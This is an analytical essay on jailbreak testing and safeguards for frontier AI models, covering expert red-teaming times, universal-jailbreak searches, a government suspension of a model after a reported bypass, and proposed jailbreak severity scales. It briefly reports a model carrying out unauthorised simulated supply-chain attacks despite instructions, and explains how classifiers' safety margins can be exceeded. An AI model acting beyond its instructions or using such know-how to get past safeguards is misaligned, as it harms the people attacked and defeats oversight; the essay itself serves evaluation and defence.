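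On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both systems miss. On a large service, a 1% false positive rate would also produce far too many mistaken flags for people to read, so reviewers would depend heavily on the model to set priorities well. A jailbreak that misleads Claude about a request might also mislead it when it assesses the conversation afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when someone deliberately tries to evade the safeguards.

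## Repeated safeguard tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers was one test in a longer series. The institute's experts have been trying to jailbreak leading models since the UK government founded it in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises the first two years.

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that violate the model developer's policies. They call a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. For most of its comparisons, AISI also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This excludes jailbreaks that get past refusals but make the model much less competent, as some did in tests by Nikolić and colleagues.

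AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Every model would fail a pass-or-fail test, so AISI reports how long an expert took to find the jailbreak. Davies, whose team does this work, calls this a "pretty rough metric" and says they are working on better ones.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert tried to get help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time classifiers and quicker fixes for reported jailbreaks.

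The UK government announced this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But AISI doesn't name the models, so part of the improvement may be a difference between two companies rather than progress at one.

The 10 minutes also exclude the time spent inventing the public attack, while the seven hours include the invention. The comparison therefore partly reflects whether a working attack was already public. That matters in practice because many more people can copy an attack than invent one, but the second model's defences weren't necessarily 40 times as strong.

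Luck could play a part too, because an expert may stumble on a jailbreak early. Suppose the two models were equally hard to break, and the chance of success stayed the same from one minute to the next. The chance that the second test would take at least r times as long as the first is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

With r = 42 (seven hours divided by 10 minutes), this is about 2%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result if AISI chose the two models in advance, but it is more plausible if AISI picked a striking pair from many tests.

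### Differences between harms and between developers

Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harms. Some classifiers cover only one category of harm, leaving safety training to handle the rest. AISI also found that, even within a category, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

AISI suggests that a harm is easier to defend against when the information involved has few legitimate uses. For example, a strict filter against hacking inconveniences everyone who works in computer security, while a filter against pathogen recipes affects only a small number of biologists.

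Davies thinks these differences explain why the public evidence is so confusing. A company can truthfully describe a new model as robust, and people on Twitter can post toxic answers from it soon afterwards, because the company and the Twitter users asked the model about different things.

Results also vary by developer. Davies says some of the latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much each company invests in its defences and which of its systems get the strongest ones.

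### Capability and resistance

When Davies started this work, some people thought that smarter models would recognize manipulation and refuse. AISI looked for this effect in data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. It compared how well models resisted the competition's attacks with their scores on the GPQA science questions.

Differences in GPQA scores account for less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The correlation is about 0.31, so more capable models resisted slightly better. Even this may overstate the effect of capability, because companies that can afford to build the most capable models can probably also fund more safety work.

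AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that its filter can't. Wei and colleagues' results pointed to the same weakness.

### Finding and fixing jailbreaks at OpenAI

AISI reports the jailbreaks it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them before AISI tests again. Davies says his team found, reported and helped fix a number of attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025.

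In spring 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many turns. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed system.

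OpenAI did more of the searching itself for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, a safety document from July 2026, OpenAI describes automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of A100 chips. A single chip would need 80 years for that. OpenAI tried out the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps:

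| Conditions | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, strengthened safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows imply a jailbreak tax of less than 1%, so the jailbreak left nearly all of the model's hacking ability intact.

The last two rows are harder to interpret, because one blocked step may be enough to ruin a long task. Suppose each task takes 200 steps, the safeguards check every step independently, and a single block ends the task. To complete 10% of the tasks rather than 83%, the jailbreak must have got past about 99% of the checks. If the strengthened safeguards caught only one step in 20, the attacker would complete about 0.003% of the tasks, which would show up as 0%. The result is good evidence that this particular jailbreak no longer works for long attacks,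 but much weaker evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a single harmful question.

OpenAI argues that long attacks are the ones that matter for cybersecurity, because serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would face steeply rising effort and get worse results. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

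### The results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Four private red-teaming organisations tested the new safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before the launch.

AISI, however, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, then released the model, although AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. In August, OpenAI released an updated version of Sol with the same safeguards.

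In simpler tests, Sol's responses had met OpenAI's cyber standards in 98.1% of cases drawn from real use and 99.8% of synthetic ones. Such scores show how the model treats ordinary users and unsophisticated attackers, but they predicted poorly what AISI's experts would find.

OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find them. AISI needed only a few hours, but it had advantages that real attackers lack. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Detailed feedback like this can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attack needs, as earlier search programs showed. It's hard to say whether the same experts would have needed days or weeks without this help.

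In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports that its own tests found no universal jailbreak in the same model. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because a failed search is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists.

OpenAI's safeguards were also stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, consistent with AISI's earlier results. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber ones. But the model's own refusals in biology were slightly weaker than those of GPT-5.5, with safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe requests, compared with 95.8%. In exchange, it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless biology requests in OpenAI's test, down from 8.3%.

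### Comparing the times

Taken together, AISI's times don't form a simple trend:

| Model | Area of harm | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of the two models released in 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second model, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's 2025 talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
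| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Cyber misuse | Often within hours, in every round |

The six hours for GPT-5.5 is much longer than the 10 minutes for harms other than biological misuse in 2025. Cybersecurity may have become one of the better-defended areas since then, but the two times are for different models, and the earlier harms were not necessarily cyberattacks.

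The testers have also changed. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If both sides improve at the same rate, the time stays at six or seven hours even though the defences are much better. If the testers failed to improve, the defences would look better than they are. AISI's automated method against classifiers could also make later attacks much quicker. A fairer comparison would have the same people attack an old model and a new one with the same tools and access.

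These times don't measure how long an ordinary attacker would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the second model, but a novice can also wait for someone else to publish one. The expert's time is therefore a better measure of how soon a new jailbreak might appear than of how soon an amateur could use it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't include the effect of any filters around the models. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, which fits AISI's view that resistance comes from deliberate effort.

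But an average like this can hide a universal jailbreak. If a test used 12 templates equally often, and 11 always failed while one always worked, the model would refuse 91.7% of requests. An attacker would use only the template that worked. OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust also rests on internal and external attempts to jailbreak it, which are better suited to finding such a template.

AISI ran two of its own tests of the Astra models without the public safeguards, so these tests did not measure how well the safeguards work. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs without being jailbroken, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In December, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts,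 at a median cost of $168 per run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. These results give some idea of what a jailbroken model could do if the jailbreak preserved its abilities, as those for Sol appeared to.

### Sustained pressure

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to compare models on 17 independent benchmarks. Its results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Yet biological misuse was among the best-defended areas in AISI's tests.

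iAfrica gives no figures for this finding, but the tracker's results for prompt injection illustrate how persistence can pay off. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 0.16%, and an attacker who makes 150 attempts succeeds 21% of the time. In practice the attempts won't be independent. Some targets may withstand any number of similar attacks, while a determined attacker will learn from the failures. Still, a test that stops after 15 attempts can make a model look safer than it would be against someone who keeps going.

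### Models that anyone can download

A developer can respond to sustained attacks on its own service by banning accounts or updating a filter. It loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, which lets anyone download the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep using copies of the old one.

The attacker can also run the model without filters and train away its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did, which makes a universal jailbreak hardly necessary. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so an attack that takes five hours on a closed model would take 20 minutes on an open-weight one. AISI found similar attack times for closed models from developers with weaker defences, but those developers can still strengthen the models they host.

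Open-weight models also did worse in Gray Swan's tracker. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time in the same prompt-injection test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that a company that hosts an open model itself needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns what an attacker wants to know. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Someone who has the removed data can try to train the model on it.

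AISI thinks safeguards on the best closed models are still worthwhile because they provide an "adaptation buffer", its term for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be shrinking. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability could be available to download by about the middle of 2027.

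## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity ratings that followed

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time, after companies reported a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone less than four days after its release and brought it back almost three weeks later. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and neither could point to an accepted severity scale. By November, two such scales had been proposed.

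### From the release to Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on Tuesday, 9 June. It released Claude Mythos 5 the same day, but because that version has fewer safeguards, only a few trusted organisations received it, for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the best human experts. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards.

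According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told government officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected.

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the posted answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, and had not got past the classifiers, which run separately.

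Under the usual, wider definition, getting a model to drop its refusals is a jailbreak. But on Fable 5, this would help an attacker little if the classifiers still blocked the dangerous answers. Screenshots aren't enough to establish whether they did, because a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer. Anthropic's assessment doesn't settle the question either, because the company was judging its own product.

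On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found another way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios wondered why Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, would do the company so much damage. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

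### The directive of 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to a company statement that Willison quoted.

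The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### What the technique obtained

The Amazon researchers used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen as few, minor and already known. It then tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

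Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings, and that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from AI models.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have found worse flaws in other software. To rule that out, someone would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't say how many such attempts it made. Even if the technique failed on all of 100 hard cases, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because a technique with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of failing every time (0.97¹⁰⁰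 ≈ 0.05).

The public learned the government's reasoning mostly from unnamed sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the directive by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An administration official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes the administration as calling the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner".

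Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the output it had already produced, while the officials considered the abilities it could still unlock. On the officials' view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can write the same code, because GPT-5.5 has no Mythos-level abilities for an improved bypass to unlock. That seems a sound reason to close a bypass quickly, but a weaker one for a 90-minute deadline, especially as Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by that evening.

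Anthropic also argued that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and still said so on 30 June. However, CNAS reports, citing the model's documentation, that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both can be true if AISI's jailbreak was not universal, or if Anthropic does not count jailbreaks it fixed before release.

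### The safety margin

Anthropic called the Amazon finding a borderline case, saying the technique had worked only on requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. This defence depends on how the company sets its classifiers.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and theft of data. The classifiers should always block these.
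- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and writing exploits. Professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 should refuse it until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates. The classifiers are not meant to block these, but sometimes do.

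The blocked requests in the last two categories make up the safety margin. An invented example shows what it is for. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and serious harm begins at 70. If the filter blocks only requests that score 70 or more, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points lets through requests with true scores of up to 90. If the filter blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same jailbreak lets through nothing with a true score above 60. In general, a jailbreak reaches seriously harmful requests only if

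j > h − t

where j is the number of points by which the jailbreak lowers the score, h is the score at which serious harm begins, and t is the score at which the filter starts to block. The safety margin is h − t, which is 0 in the first case and 30 in the second.

The margin works best against jailbreaks that make a request look slightly more harmless. A jailbreak that hides the subject from the classifier altogether might lower the score by 80 points, and no tolerable margin would be wide enough to catch it.

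Anthropic uses the same picture to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, and sometimes the ambiguous requests beyond it, but not the core harms. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains only a specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

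For the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, that seems right if other models can find them too. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use and says that Fable 5 should not generate exploits automatically. It makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for exploits that other models can write. The technique therefore seems to have gone slightly beyond the safety margin at least once, though the definition of a minor jailbreak is loose enough to include that.

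The safety margin in Fable 5's filters also affects ordinary users. In the week of the launch, Understanding AI wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives a first-hand account of using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, during which the classifier intervened and passed the conversation to Opus 4.8.

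A developer can also shrink the margin again, as Anthropic later did in another field, biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now flags far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

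Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They would also trigger about 99 blocks, which ought to attract attention.

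The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Users had already complained before the change that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If so, the patch does little to stop anyone from getting the results in the Amazon report. It is useful mainly as a precaution, in case the officials were right and the technique could have got more harmful output from Fable 5.

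The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had issued the directive, so it was not an obvious ally of Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from CAISI's tests. Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim that it did. A month later, an automated search by FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 either, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

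The case also has unusually clear dates for the report and the fix. Amazon called the government on 11 June, and users got the patched model 20 days later, on 1 July. Anthropic's earlier plan for weapons-related jailbreaks allowed one to ten days for most fixes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 20 days include negotiations and government testing, and nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 while the model was offline. The classifier may have been ready well before the model returned.

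### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

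The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and Anthropic intends each step up to be several times more serious than the last. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It runs from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the model produces work at the level of a domain expert, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.
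- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
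- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The first axis, capability gain, concerns knowledge of hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak might greatly help an expert hacker and still be very awkward to use.

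If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three possible reasons for raising it:

- a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software
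- no fix is likely soon
- the jailbreak can be combined with others into something worse.

Adding scores may look crude for a scale whose steps are meant to multiply, but the two fit together if the scores behave like logarithms:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease of use) + log(ease of finding)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, CJS-4 would be 125 times as serious as CJS-1. The stopping rule also makes sense on this reading, because if a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, multiplying zero by a large number of targets still gives zero.

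Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak is used. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while one that obtains a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

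### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It, too, covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is testing the framework on different jailbreaks and has asked for comments by 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings until then.

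The four axes are close to Anthropic's, but each runs from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each:

| Axis | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
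| Ease of deployment | A person with a lot of expertise must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The axes fall into two groups, severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use). The framework adds the scores from the two groups into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating through its other scores. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but through ordinary measures such as the platform's usage policies.

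The capability gain scale can suggest two different scores for a complete jailbreak of a weak model. The jailbreak gives the user everything the model could do without safeguards, which suggests the top score of 3, but nothing that other tools can't already do, which suggests a 0. The Forum compares jailbreaks with existing tools, so 0 is presumably the intended score.

The standard for the top scope score is also lower than the standards FAR.AI and Anthropic's bounty used for calling a jailbreak universal. A jailbreak gets the top score if it works for two unrelated kinds of attack, even if it often fails within each.

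### Scoring two jailbreaks

If Anthropic has described the Amazon finding correctly, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would have received the lowest rating available. Other models could produce everything in the report, so the capability gain would be 0. That alone would make it CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, and it would limit the final rating on the Forum's.

The officials could have accepted either scale and still disagreed by arguing that the technique could reach abilities no other model has. The capability gain would then have been well above 0, and the other three scores would have counted. A common scale would at least have narrowed the argument to one number that both sides could test.

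Suppose that an automated search costing $100 finds a template that works for most kinds of cyberattack. A novice can use it on the first try, it leaves the model's abilities intact, and someone posts it online. This template would get the highest score on every axis of both scales. It also closely resembles the shared prompt that Anthropic rates CJS-4.

The next table changes one property of this template at a time, using the Forum's points. The scores are illustrative, and the totals assume all four axes count equally.

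| Jailbreak | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal template, posted online | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Universal template, found at great cost and kept private | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Jailbreak for a single task, posted online | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Jailbreak for a single task, found at great cost and kept private | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Breadth and ease of discovery each account for up to a quarter of the total. The two middle rows have the same total, but a developer should probably worry more about the private universal template. It can become public in an afternoon, which raises its total from 9 to 12 without any change in the template, while a jailbreak for a single task will usually remain limited to that task.

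Reporting a template in confidence keeps it from most attackers if finding it takes months of specialist work, but achieves much less if anyone can find a similar one for $100. Anthropic's rule accounts for this by giving the full score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public.

### What the ratings leave out

Neither scale accounts for where the jailbroken model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak in a customer service chatbot is a very different problem from the same jailbreak in a system that can change a company's live servers by itself. Its writer expects that organisations will have to add that context themselves and that most won't, judging by how they use CVSS.

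CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government has since stopped using the scores to set its repair deadlines. Anthropic's and the Forum's scales do include ease of use and ease of discovery, which affect how likely an attack is, but they too estimate risk rather than record actual attacks.

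CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them have rough equivalents in the other two scales: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it has spread. The fourth, depth, has no equivalent there and distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth seems worth adding if, as OpenAI argues, serious help with hacking takes many exchanges. A jailbreak that obtains many kinds of harmful answer, but only one at a time, would score high on breadth yet might be of little use in a real attack.

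Ratings are also hard to interpret because the baseline moves. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a jailbreak that gives attackers something new in January could score 0 by autumn even if nobody has fixed it. A rating therefore means little without a date. The baseline also includes other companies' models. If one company sells a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers already have its abilities, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model of similar ability scores lower. The lower score fairly describes the added risk, but one developer's carelessness can make jailbreaks of another developer's model look harmless.

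Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that an existing standards group run it, such as OWASP, a software security organisation. The writer discloses being a founding member of OWASP's competing project for rating AI vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's, but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write it.

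### Where to report a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outside researchers often have no safe way to report jailbreaks. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers he criticises. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has tried to report jailbreaks himself.

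They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and researchers have to apply to join. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's forbids them to reveal even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, and that company needs the warning when a template transfers between models.

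Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI gives for such problems and included evidence that it had obtained step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute that fixes are slow, pointing to filters that learn from a few examples. Google may have been thinking of retraining the model itself, which takes much longer.

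The two critics accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to attackers, but they object to permanent secrecy. They would let the agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or a deadline has passed. They would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers at any time.

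Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks comes close to this. The company launched it on HackerOne when it brought Fable 5 back. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

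Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure of the suspension rather than the size of the risk, because the weapons programme remains closed. The programme may instead remain closed because a leak from it could do more lasting damage. Defenders can often repair software after an attack method becomes public, but they have no comparable way to fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen. That would justify strict rules about prompts and answers, though hardly a permanent ban on mentioning resolved jailbreaks.

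The cyber programme pays nothing, which is a weakness of its own. Anthropic itself has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by rules that researchers can't see, and they have a reason to grade them low because they want to advertise that their models withstand testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's published scale, which partly addresses this problem. They would add an appeal to an independent expert and public statistics on how often the company overrules that expert. They also suspect that developers leave some reports unanswered because a written record could help someone sue them later. Their main evidence is that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability, though it later withdrew its support. This shows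 that at least one company worries about liability, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it.

Better channels might not have prevented the events of June. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it could surely have reached the right people at the company, but it still called the White House. The source who defended the government blamed Anthropic's response to the report.

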